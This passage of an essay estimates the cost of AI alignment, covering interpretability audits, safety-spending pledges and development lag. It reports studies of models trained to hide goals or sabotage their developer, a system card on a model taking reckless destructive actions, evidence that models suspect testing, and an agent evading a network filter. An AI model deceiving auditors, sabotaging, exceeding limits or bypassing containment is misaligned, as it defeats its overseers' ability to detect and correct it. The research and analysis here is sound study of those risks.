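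The calculation depends most on the number of features. Templeton and colleagues thought their dictionaries were probably orders of magnitude too small, and that finding every feature in every layer would take much more compute than training the model. The result is similar for the assumed model. Gao and colleagues found that the text an autoencoder needs grows roughly as the 0.65 power of its number of features. A dictionary 100 times as large would then need 20 times as much text and cost 2,000 times as much to train. For one place in one layer, that is $320 million, more than the whole model cost.

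### How the cost grows with the model

Auditing a model at a fixed level of detail takes a smaller share of its training compute as models grow. If the next model has ten times as many parameters and trains on ten times as much text, its training will take 100 times the compute. If the extra parameters make it about 2.15 times as deep and its activations 2.15 times as long, autoencoders of the same size for every layer would take only 4.6 times as much compute. The audit's share of training compute would then fall by a factor of about 21.

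But a dictionary of the same size wouldn't describe the larger model as well. Gao and colleagues compared models from the GPT-4 family and found that larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same accuracy. For larger models, accuracy also improved more slowly as the dictionary grew. Under their rule for how much text a dictionary needs, the compute to train it grows as the 1.65 power of its size. The audit's share therefore stays constant if the dictionary has to grow about 6.4-fold for the new model, and rises if it has to grow more. As they point out, the rule must break down eventually, because each feature would otherwise learn from less and less text.

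Covering each layer separately also misses features that the model spreads across several layers. McDougall and colleagues trained autoencoders that span layers to find these features. In a naive implementation, the compute grows with the square of the number of layers. The researchers cut this to roughly linear growth, but the number of parameters still grows with the square. They trained the version that spans every layer only for models with 270 million and 1 billion parameters.

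Developers can reuse some of the work within one generation of models. McDougall and colleagues made autoencoders for the chat versions of Gemma 3 by training the base models' autoencoders further on chat data, since alignment training usually leaves most features usable. A careful developer could therefore train its autoencoders while alignment training was still under way, which would shorten the delay before release. A newly pretrained model would need new autoencoders, so most of this expense recurs with each generation.

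### What people and agents find

Investigators' labour costs little in the estimate above, but finding enough skilled people may be harder than paying them. In the best-known exercise, an auditing game that Anthropic ran in 2025, one group trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and keep it secret, and teams of human researchers tried to discover the goal.

In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Anthropic's researchers tried the same game with an AI agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. The agent solved the game 13% of the time, partly because it tended to stick with its first idea. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Access to interpretability tools and training data was key to winning. The researchers had developed the agent on the same game, so the success rate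 may be lower on an unfamiliar model.

A different agent found seven of ten planted behaviours by holding hundreds of conversations at once, but it left people with many suspicious transcripts to read. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested whether a person working with such an agent could catch a saboteur. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work and kept two harmless versions for comparison. An AI agent produced about 2,100 test conversations. One experienced researcher had two hours to review the results and judged all five models correctly.

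Reading every conversation at an assumed five minutes each would have taken him 175 hours, so the agent reduced the labour by nearly 99%. But it couldn't replace him, because its summary report and average scores identified only one of the three saboteurs. The evidence against the other two got lost among thousands of conversations. The saboteurs also didn't try to hide. Treutlein and colleagues hadn't trained them to conceal anything, and one wrote in its reasoning that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic.

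The exercise didn't need any of the expensive steps, since the researcher read only what the models had written. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested whether those steps help. The team gave each of 56 models one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, then trained the models not to confess. An agent running Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

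The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the model. It used a helper AI to write many openings for the model to continue as plain text, outside the usual chat format. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any kind of model. Steering a model's activations towards honesty reduced the agent's success to 22.3%.

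Sheshadri and colleagues' results seem to contradict the 2025 finding that interpretability tools were key, but the way researchers plant a behaviour may explain much of the difference. Some AuditBench models learned their behaviour from documents that described it, a method modelled on the 2025 game. Internal tools raised average success on the easier of these models from 40.2% to 46.9%, but did not help with models that had learned from examples of the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues also saw agents neglect a useful tool, fail to separate its signal from noise, or draw the wrong conclusion from good evidence.

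Anthropic later tested three interpretability tools that had helped in earlier games. AI agents tried to predict a model's behaviour from transcripts, and some could also examine its activations with one of the tools up to five times. Agents with a tool predicted no better than agents with only transcripts, even when Anthropic used different models and tried to get the agents to use the tools better. If this holds generally, a developer could skip spending most of the $97 million and lose little, at least while models behave as openly as these did.

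Labelling features no longer seems to need experts. *Automating interpretability with agents* presents an agent that uses tools to test and revise its descriptions of features. The agent scored as well as a standard automated method, and both scored better than human experts. However, some of the standard method's labels were factually wrong.

### Audits of released models

Anthropic now inspects its models' internals before releasing them. Its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to reach a user's goal. Interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. The analyses helped rule out an innocent mistake, though they weren't how the behaviour was discovered. Anthropic's July card describes Claude Opus 5 as the company's most aligned model yet on the automated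 audit, which scores behaviour.

Time may limit these audits more than money does. In April 2026, Anthropic had an earlier model, Mythos Preview, review its alignment report on Claude Opus 4.7. The review said the evaluation was done under real time pressure. In the estimate above, a month of investigation adds about 17% to a six-month release cycle, even though the investigators cost only 0.2% as much as the training run.

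### The part that the autoencoder leaves out

Critics of this kind of audit object that it explains only part of what a model computes. Templeton and colleagues' autoencoders left up to 35% of the variation in Sonnet's activations unexplained. Gao and colleagues measured the gap more directly by replacing one layer's activations in GPT-4 with their autoencoder's reconstruction. The altered model predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The same autoencoder scored 98.2% on a more common scale that uses deleting the activations as its baseline, but deleting them does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction scores well.

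Larger autoencoders do better, but some error may remain at any size. Gao and colleagues found that a curve fit their measurements much better when it included an error term that no amount of compute removes. Published scores can also leave out difficult cases. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* notes that Qwen Scope filters out unusually large activations without specifying the threshold.

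The labels may be incomplete too. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* raises the concern that naming a feature after the text that activates it most strongly "gives a false sense of security". By its account, most of the text that activates the Golden Gate Bridge feature has nothing to do with the bridge.

Researchers who use these methods can reply that one good clue may be enough for an audit, even without a complete explanation. In the 2025 experiments, an agent noticed internal signs that a model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed it by talking to the model. Neither the missing 35% nor an imprecise label would have mattered. Sonnet's autoencoders were trained only on text, but some of their features responded to images of the same concepts, so they may also respond to forms of deception that no one has seen before.

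The reply works well when an audit finds something but is much weaker when it finds nothing, because a hidden goal could be in the part that the autoencoder misses. A developer that wants to cite a clean audit in a safety case needs some reason to think that the missing part is harmless.

### What a passed audit would justify

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model has a hidden aim. Its audit never accuses a harmless model and catches 58% of harmful ones, the best rate in AuditBench. If the model passes, the remaining chance of a hidden aim is

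(0.10 × 0.42) / (0.10 × 0.42 + 0.90) ≈ 4.5%.

The audit has roughly halved the risk. With a 20% detection rate, a pass would lower the risk only to about 8%. A 58% detection rate is generous, because Sheshadri and colleagues' agents knew that each model had a planted behaviour and had ten guesses to name it.

Nobody knows the detection rate for a superhuman model. Researchers can measure detection rates only for aims they planted themselves, which may be easier to find than aims that arise on their own. A superhuman model may also use concepts that people don't have, and neither people nor weaker AI models could reliably label the features for those concepts. If a stronger AI labelled them, the developer would have to trust that AI.

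A model may also recognise that it is being audited. *Section 4a*, a summary of the system card for Mythos Preview, reports that in about 29% of the conversations in the model's behavioural audit, internal evidence suggested it was privately considering whether it was being tested. A developer who read only the model's written reasoning would miss any suspicion it never wrote down. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed Opus 4.7's internal representation of being tested, the model became more deceptive. This kind of experiment can show how much a model's good behaviour depends on its belief that it is being tested, if researchers have found the right representation to suppress.

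Using AI agents to save labour can make an inspection less independent. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* points out that the system card's AI evaluators came largely from the same family as the model they judged, so their agreement could reflect shared assumptions. A developer could hire outside auditors or use a rival's model, but it would then have to give them access to one of its most valuable secrets.

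Repeated audits also weaken the evidence. If a model fails, its developer will probably retrain it and audit it again. Suppose each retraining leaves the hidden aim in place and each audit independently has a 58% chance of catching it. The model then has a 1 − 0.58³ ≈ 80% chance of passing at least one of three audits. The developer can reduce that chance by finding out why the model failed before retraining it, or by holding back some tests for the final version, but both take time that a competitor could spend on its next model.

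## Published estimates and resource pledges

Developers can price an audit, a monitor or a safety case separately, but public debate is mostly about totals. These totals may be estimates of what alignment requires, promises, or records of spending, and they are easy to confuse because people often quote them all as bare percentages. For example, three OpenAI figures include 20% but measure different things. Leike guessed that aligning InstructGPT cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of its compute to aligning superintelligence, and in 2026 it estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the compute used by whatever is being monitored.

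According to the full headline of Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación*, AI companies already devote 20% of their resources to alignment problems. The article later explains that OpenAI did not claim to be devoting 20% of its chips, budget or researchers to them.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

When OpenAI launched its Superalignment team in July 2023, it promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning superintelligence, and hoped to solve the core technical challenges in the same four years. Leike, who led the team with OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, tweeted that "20% of compute is not a small amount" (AIwire, *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI*, 2023).

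The pledged compute was a large amount in 2023, but it was a fifth of a fixed stock, so its share of OpenAI's total would shrink with every new purchase of chips. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of compute in the first year and tripled that every year, giving it 4,000 unit-years over four years. If it had reserved 20 units for alignment throughout, alignment would have received 80 unit-years, or 2% of the total. If it had instead treated the pledge as 20 unit-years and used five a year, alignment would have received 0.5%. The growth rate is invented, but a fast-growing company could keep this promise in full while devoting far less than 20% of its compute to alignment.

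Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reports that nobody told the OpenAI team that was promised the compute whether to expect 20% each year, 5% a year, or 1–2% for three years and most of the compute in the fourth. Under the last interpretation, OpenAI could have given the team very little until mid-2026 and still claimed to be on schedule.

About six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never got close to 20% under any interpretation of the pledge. Its compute came out of the regular budget, which OpenAI reassesses every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra capacity between budgets, but managers routinely turned the team down. Some sources said access got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with the board to fire Altman and staff forced the board to bring him back. Another thought the shortage had existed from the start. The team published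 the weak-to-strong experiments, but one source said the lack of compute held back its more ambitious ideas. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people less than a year into the four-year pledge.

Kahn's sources were anonymous and OpenAI didn't respond to his questions, so neither side has provided an accounting. But all the sources agreed on the main point, and Leike said publicly when he resigned that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Altman and Brockman responded to Leike by describing an approach that emphasized testing models in development over theoretical work about future ones.

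According to Windows Central's *Sam Altman re-prioritizes safety processes at OpenAI*, Altman wrote in August 2024 that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company". He presented this as the promise from July 2023, but the two differed. In 2023, OpenAI had said that the new team's work came on top of its existing work on making products like ChatGPT safe. Altman's version counted that existing work too, so OpenAI could reach 20% without using any computing resources for work on superintelligence. Windows Central also described the 20% minimum as "up to 20%".

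OpenAI's 2023 announcement contains no estimate of how much compute alignment would need. An estimate would have been hard to make because the amount depended on the efficiency of an automated alignment researcher that didn't exist yet. OpenAI seems to have chosen the 20 percent it pledged as a round number that would show it was serious while leaving enough compute to run the rest of the company.

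### What people say alignment requires

Yudkowsky's threshold, which he took from other kinds of engineering, is 50% more development time. Other people have named shares of money or compute instead.

The best-known proposal dates from October 2023, when Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethics. *Science* published a later version of their paper in 2024. A developer that spent exactly a third would spend half as much on this work as on the rest of its AI research, which is a development tax of 50% if a corner-cutting rival skips all of it. This matches Yudkowsky's 50% only by coincidence, since his figure measures time rather than money. The third also covers much more than alignment, because ethics includes problems such as bias. Bengio, Hinton and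 their colleagues compared it with what companies spend on capabilities, so it reflects their priorities and is not an estimate of how much spending safety would require.

ptd (2026), in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, at least gives a basis for both numbers. ECI is the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. The 25% comes from nuclear power, where safety often accounts for 20–30% of a plant's capital cost. The 205 comes from comparing disasters. ptd, a pseudonymous LessWrong contributor, puts the worst nuclear accident at $700 billion and the most damaging AI attack so far, arguably a 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, at $3–6 billion. The strongest public model at the time, GPT-6 Astra, scored 169. ptd assumes that danger doubles with every five points, so a score of 205 means

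2^((205 − 169) / 5) = 2^7.2 ≈ 147

times as much danger, or a possible loss of roughly $440–880 billion from one attack. That range includes the nuclear figure.

ptd admits that the doubling rule is heavily simplified, and the result is very sensitive to it. If danger doubled every ten points instead, matching the nuclear accident would take a score of about 240. The 25% has a bigger problem, because nuclear engineers spend it on containment buildings and cooling systems that they know how to build. The share of a power plant's cost that goes to proven safety equipment says little about the cost of research that might fail. ptd doesn't claim that 25% would be enough and mainly wants companies to accept a concrete commitment with a trigger, which would set a precedent for stricter ones. A round number can do that job perfectly well.

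A proper estimate of need would start from the danger and work out how much each additional unit of safety compute reduces it. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, builds an economic model that does this. A lab divides its compute between capability research, safety research and customers, while a regulator tries to minimise the chance of catastrophe within limits on how much service customers lose and how long any capability is delayed. In the model, if racing at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, moving compute from customers to safety research, mostly early on, cuts the chance to 51%. If racing carries a 25% chance, the same policy cuts it to 14%. Among the rules Gan tested, also cutting capability research lowers either figure by less than one further percentage point.

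Even the better policies in the model leave a very large risk, so it doesn't establish what share of compute would make AI safe. Its results also depend on assumptions about how quickly safety research reduces danger, which nobody has measured. But it does show that the effect of a pledge depends on where the compute comes from. Compute taken from customers reduces the developer's revenue without changing its capability schedule, while compute taken from capability research delays the next model. The same 25% pledge could therefore affect two companies quite differently.

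The AI Futures Project's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an example in which a company cuts capability work from 66% of its compute to 20% and uses 51% to serve customers. The remaining 29% is split among safety research, safeguards and idle chips. Dean and Larsen chose these shares to slow AI down, so the 29% isn't an estimate of how much compute alignment needs.

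### What developers report spending

The clearest recent figure published is from Anthropic, which used about 6% of its AI research compute for safety work in a sample week in July 2026 (Soni, Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*). The share was 12% for research carried out by AI. *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (EconoTimes, 2026) dates the week to July 13–20.

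If 12% of the compute for AI-run research went to safety and the overall average was 6%, the share in the rest of Anthropic's research must have been below 6%. This difference fits the evidence that agents can already do some alignment research cheaply, though one week of data is too short to show a trend.

Anthropic made the measurement itself and calls it conservative, because it classed compute as capability work when it served safety and capability equally. That rule could matter a lot for work like RLHF, which made InstructGPT both safer and more useful. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company also gave two other caveats: a share of compute understates some safety research, which depends more on people than on chips, and AI companies have no standard method for such measurements. OpenAI or Google DeepMind could count the same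 work differently and report a much higher figure.

Dean and Larsen's example of a company that isn't slowing down makes the problem concrete. It spends 64% of its compute on capability research, 4% on other research, 4% on classifiers that watch for misuse, 19% on ordinary customer use and the rest on smaller items. If all the other research is safety work, the company could honestly report any of these figures:

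- 4% of its compute goes to safety research.
- 6% of its research compute goes to safety, since 4 / (64 + 4) ≈ 5.9%.
- 8% of its compute goes to safety, including the classifiers.

OpenAI's monitoring figure is a percentage of the activity that OpenAI monitors, so it doesn't fit on this list. OpenAI requires monitoring whenever anyone uses Astra, and when it uses reinforcement learning to train models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol or tests those models with tools. Xataka notes that the overhead varies widely with the workload.

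Staff numbers can mislead in a similar way. In August 2026, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. None of this is alignment in Christiano's sense, because it doesn't change what a model is trying to do. Security engineers prevent model theft, reliability engineers keep the service running, and privacy engineers protect customers' data. A model would need all three however well aligned it was.

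Most of that work probably isn't part of the alignment tax either. Even a careless developer has reason to pay for reliability and privacy, because it loses customers when its service crashes or leaks their data. Security is a partial exception, because tighter access controls also make it harder for an agent to break out of its test environment, and a careless developer might skip some of them. That part of the security work is safety spending, but it contains a misaligned model rather than aligning it. Counting the 150 engineers as alignment staff would therefore greatly overstate both the careful developer's spending on alignment and the size of the tax.

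### Public and philanthropic money

Funding outside the companies is small. The UK AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, an international fund for independent alignment research. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* put the fund's total at more than £27 million ($34 million) after OpenAI joined in February 2026. Grants typically range from £50,000 to £1 million, so the fund could support about 27 of the largest projects. The whole fund would pay for roughly a third of the $97 million audit estimated earlier for a single large model.

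The size of the fund reflects what donors gave, but the fund can support work that company spending might not cover. OpenAI said that independent researchers can pursue ideas that don't fit any company's plans, including work that would matter if today's dominant methods failed to scale. It also said that its money wouldn't influence which projects receive grants. That independence is important because over a fifth of the fund now comes from one of the developers whose methods are in question.

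The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has promised far more. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports that it pledged $25 billion for health and "AI resilience" in October 2025, and said in March 2026 that it would invest at least $1 billion that year. The $25 billion has no time frame, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026), and would last 25 years at $1 billion a year.

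The amount that will go to alignment is unclear from these announcements. Health is a major focus, and the resilience programme covers biological threats and product safety for young people as well as model safety. In 2024, the latest year with public tax data, the nonprofit gave away about $7.6 million, including a $950,000 superalignment research grant to the University of California, Berkeley, and $1 million to an AI safety fund that has since disbanded.

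In China, independent safety research has "basically no money", according to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem*. The country has plenty of billionaires, but its charity law requires charities to work under the leadership of the Communist Party, which makes independent organisations hard to fund. Chinese developers can use published research instead of paying for all of it themselves, but someone still has to adapt the methods to each company's models. China has few independent researchers to do that or to check companies' claims.

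### The figures together

| Kind | Date | Figure | Unit | Basis | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Required | 2017 | Yudkowsky: at least 50% more, or two years if that is less | Calendar time | Comparison with other engineering | No direct test |
| Required | October 2023 | Bengio, Hinton and others: at least a third | AI research budgets, for safety and ethics | Comparison with capability spending | Anthropic's safety share of research compute was 6% in July 2026 |
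| Required | November 2026 | ptd: 25% | Compute, by an ECI score of 205 | Safety's share of the cost of nuclear plants | Not yet due |
| Promised | July 2023 | OpenAI: 20% | Compute secured by that date, over four years | None given | Team never came close, according to Kahn's sources |
| Promised | August 2024 | OpenAI: at least 20% | Computing resources, for all safety work | The 2023 pledge | Unknown |
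| Promised | October 2025 | OpenAI Foundation: $25 billion | Grants for health and AI resilience | None given | At least $1 billion planned for 2026 |
| Promised | February 2026 | Alignment Project: over £27 million | Grants for alignment research | Total of donors' contributions | Grants typically of £50,000 to £1 million |
| Spent | 2022 | Leike: 5–20% | GPT-3's development cost | Rough guess | OpenAI released InstructGPT |
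| Spent | 2024 | OpenAI's nonprofit: $7.6 million | Grants of every kind | Tax filing | $1.95 million went to two AI safety grants |
| Spent | July 2026 | Anthropic: 6% | AI research compute in one week | Anthropic's own measurement | Anthropic plans regular updates |
| Spent | August 2026 | OpenAI: about 20% | Extra compute on monitored activity | OpenAI's own estimate | Required for its most capable models |
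| Spent | August 2026 | Anthropic: about 150 engineers | Staff moved from product work | Anthropic's announcement | Security, reliability and privacy work |

None of the pledges came with a calculation of the resources alignment needs. The figures under "required" are based on comparisons with other fields or with capability spending. The only spending figure for aligning a whole model is Leike's guess about InstructGPT, which is far from superhuman. These figures therefore don't show whether Anthropic's 6% is too little.

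### What a company would have to publish

Outsiders would first need to know what a company actually spent. Dean and Larsen want each company to log every job on its chips, with the number of chip-hours, the owner and the code or data involved. The company would then sort the jobs into capability work and everything else, counting any job that improves capabilities at all as capability work. It would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with its method and estimated error rate. It would also describe about 30 randomly chosen non-capability projects. An outside auditor would check the result.

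The random sample is probably the most useful part for judging alignment spending, because outsiders could see whether "safety" meant research on deceptive models or better spam filters. Dean and Larsen also want the reports to go through channels that punish false statements, starting with the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires and later moving to financial disclosures. They warn that companies could still manipulate the numbers, for example by buying compute elsewhere or relabelling capability research.

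They think stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to cheat. If that means 6% of all compute, an audit could check whether a company has cut capability research from 66% to 20%, but the error would be too large to check a safety budget of 4%. For a budget that small, the auditor would have to inspect the safety projects directly.

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, and that the evaluators will monitor measurements such as its compute shares.

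A perfect audit would only show how much a company spent. To show that the amount came from an estimate of need, the company would also have to publish the risk it was willing to accept, the alignment problems it had to solve to get there, and how much it expected to spend on each one. It could estimate this spending fairly well for monitoring and audits, where it has bills to work from. For open research problems, it could report what its alignment teams asked for and what they received. If a company used 6% of its research compute on alignment after its teams had asked for 15%, the nine-point gap would be more informative to outsiders than the 6%, because it would show how much useful work the researchers thought they were leaving undone. Teams may exaggerate their requests, so the company would also need to say what the extra compute was for and why it refused. If OpenAI had published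 such a record in 2024, outsiders wouldn't have needed Kahn's anonymous sources to learn that its managers were turning down the Superalignment team's requests.

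## How many months a careful developer would lose

A company that raised the safety share of its research compute from 6% to 15% would have less left for making its models more capable. The harm to the company would depend on how far it fell behind and how close its rivals were. An expense that looks large in dollars can cause only a short delay, because the computing power developers use grows quickly.

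### Turning compute into time

Suppose two developers have the same chips and ideas, but the careful one needs k times as much effective compute to build an equally capable model. If effective compute grows g-fold every year, the careful developer matches its rival's current model once its own compute has grown k-fold. That takes L years, where g^L = k, so

L = ln k / ln g.

Growth in training compute and improvements in algorithms and data both contribute to g. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, which is nearly a 3-fold gain each year. Multiplying the two rates gives g ≈ 15.

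A 10% overhead then delays the developer by ln 1.1 / ln 15 ≈ 0.035 years, or 13 days. Doubling the compute needed adds a delay of about 3 months, and a tenfold overhead adds about 10 months. Each further factor of ten adds another 10 months, so a hundredfold overhead delays the developer by less than two years.

The same formula converts many of the costs estimated so far if we treat them as compute that the developer could have put into training. A cost that takes a share s of the budget then becomes k = 1 / (1 − s).

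| Cost | k | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's 6% safety share of research compute | 1.06 | 8 days |
| Monitoring half of all activity, at 20% extra compute | 1.1 | 13 days |
| Inspecting every layer of a trillion-parameter model | 1.39 | 6 weeks |
| Spending a third of all compute on safety | 1.5 | 8 weeks |
| Debate that quadruples reinforcement learning, where that was 40% of training | 2.2 | 3.5 months |
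| Weak-to-strong training that recovers 80% of a 10,000-fold gap | 6.3 | 8 months |

Overheads multiply, so lags add. A developer that paid the first three costs would trail by about nine weeks.

### How fast effective compute grows

The 3-fold figure for algorithms is uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2- to 6-fold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central estimate of 6-fold and a range from no improvement to 50-fold, mainly because the researchers could measure the effect of extra compute on only three families of Llama models. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho's best guess is 10-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2- and 50-fold.

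The lowest and highest estimates measure different things. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, finds progress of only 1.6-fold a year, but he holds the data and model size fixed, and Ho thinks much of the progress comes from better data. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least compute that any model has needed to reach each level of ability. Its rate may apply to a developer that is behind the leader and can learn from what the leader has already done.

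Ho also warns that some algorithms help more at larger scale. In one experiment, replacing an older type of network with a modern Transformer cut compute 6.3-fold on small training runs and 26-fold on runs 30 times larger. A developer short of compute would therefore gain less from the new algorithm. If all software gains worked this way, a careful developer couldn't count on them separately to help it catch up, and g would be 5.

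| Growth in effective compute | Assumption about software | 10% overhead | Double | Tenfold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5-fold | Gains come only from scaling up | 22 days | 5.2 months | 17 months |
| 8-fold | 1.6-fold a year | 17 days | 4.0 months | 13 months |
| 15-fold | 3-fold a year | 13 days | 3.1 months | 10 months |
| 50-fold | 10-fold a year | 9 days | 2.1 months | 7 months |
| 300-fold | 60-fold a year | 6 days | 1.5 months | 5 months |

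The growth rates differ by a factor of 60, but the lags differ by less than a factor of four. The estimate of k usually matters more than the growth rate.

Compute growth may also slow. Epoch AI estimates that longer training runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and that runs will reach an economic limit of about nine months around 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic have also been expanding faster than the world's supply of chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that they may hold a much larger share of that supply within a few years, after which their growth would depend more on total production. The computing power of new chips grows about 2.5-fold a year. If training compute slowed to that rate and algorithms still improved 3-fold, having to double the compute would delay a developer by about 4 months instead of 3.

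### Delays that grow

A fixed compute overhead leaves the careful developer a fixed number of months behind, as long as g stays the same. A one-off delay does too. A developer that spends six months inventing an alignment method and then works at its rival's speed stays six months behind.

Slower development is different. If every stage takes s times as long, then T months after both developers start, the careful one has reached the point that its rival passed at month T/s. Its lag is

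T × (1 − 1/s).

| Months since both started | Lag after a one-off six-month delay | Lag if all work takes 10% longer | Lag if all work takes 50% longer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 6 months | 1.1 months | 4 months |
| 24 | 6 months | 2.2 months | 8 months |
| 36 | 6 months | 3.3 months | 12 months |
| 48 | 6 months | 4.4 months | 16 months |

Some costs could belong in either group. If a developer reviews each new model for two weeks but starts on the next one in the meantime, it stays two weeks behind. If the next model has to wait for the review, the developer loses another two weeks with each generation. Alignment overhead also accumulates when each model builds its successor. At 10% per generation, it adds 13 days each time, or about two months after five generations.

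Spending on alignment could also slow research by taking chips and staff away from experiments. The compute formula leaves this out because it assumes both developers find better algorithms at the same time. A careful developer can limit the delay by copying other companies' breakthroughs. Ho notes that companies catch up shortly after a breakthrough if they can easily replicate it. But a developer that relies on copying will usually be at least a little behind.

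### What six months is worth

METR measures AI agents by the length of the tasks they can complete, counted in the time a human professional would need. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports that METR researchers found signs that the time this length takes to double shortened from seven months to four in 2024. In six months, task length grows 2^(6/4) ≈ 2.8-fold at the faster rate and 2^(6/7) ≈ 1.8-fold at the slower one.

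If the careful developer's agent can handle a 10-hour job, a rival six months ahead would have one that could handle a 28-hour job, or an 18-hour job at the slower rate. Customers with one-hour jobs might not notice the difference, but only the rival could sell an agent for jobs longer than 10 hours. If the rival were 13 days ahead, its agent could handle a job of just under 11 hours, and few customers would switch for that.

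On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, so six months of progress is about 7 points.

### How close the rivals are

The leaders are close together. Epoch AI found that 17 models took first place on the ECI between February 2024 and June 2026, and held it for a median of about seven weeks. Before that, GPT-4 had held it for 352 days. The longest any model has held it since is 98 days, for OpenAI's o1.

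A model's time in first place can be shorter than its developer's lead over rivals, because a company can overtake itself. OpenAI's o1-mini lost first place to o1, o3-pro lost it to GPT-5, and GPT-5 lost it to GPT-5 Pro. OpenAI led for more than six months with o1-mini and then o1. However, Epoch AI counts any increase in the score as a change of leader, even when the difference is within the margin of error.

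In mid-September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* listed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first with 166 points, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 second with 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol third with 162. At 14 points a year, Astra's two-point lead over Fable equaled about seven weeks of progress. But a different index, from Artificial Analysis (2026), had put Fable first and Astra second earlier that month. With leads this small, the ranking can depend on which tests an index uses.

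Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are further back. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that they had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. For each day, Epoch counted back to the latest date on which no closed model was significantly better than that day's best open model. When it required the open model to have actually scored higher, the average rose to six months. The gap was 8 points, or about seven months at 14 points a year, which is closer to the stricter estimate.

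The true gap may be larger still, because open models do worse on private tests than on public ones and closed developers sometimes hold back their best models. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap in cyber capabilities at 6–7 months. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14.

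Running the formula backwards, as k = g^L, shows how large an overhead would use up each gap if g is 15.

| Gap | Length | Overhead that uses it up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median time at the top of the ECI | 7 weeks | 1.4 times the compute |
| o1's time at the top | 98 days | 2.1 times |
| Open models behind closed ones, looser test | 4 months | 2.5 times |
| Open models behind closed ones, stricter test | 6 months | 3.9 times |
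| Chinese models behind American ones | 7 months | 4.9 times |
| GPT-4's time at the top | 352 days | 14 times |

A typical leader could therefore take on a 10% compute overhead and usually stay first. If the overhead doubled its compute, it would probably lose first place but stay slightly ahead of open models. A careful developer that starts level with its rivals would fall behind with any overhead.

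### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped or postponed work several times in 2026, which gives some direct evidence of what a lag costs.

| Developer | Date | What stopped | Duration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | February to June | Release of its Mythos model | About four months |
| OpenAI | August | Reinforcement learning for deployment, on its latest models | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Until August 28 | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | At least ten days |
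| Anthropic | Announced August 31 | Outside cybersecurity tests and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks |
| OpenAI | From late September | Other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | Until it was confident in new safeguards |
| OpenAI | October | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Nearly two months, until GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Anthropic | November to January 2027 | First stage of training its next model | At least six weeks |

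*Path to Astra* describes OpenAI's August pauses, and *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes Anthropic's. Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* that the September pause followed an incident on September 20, when an agent in a training run got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot.

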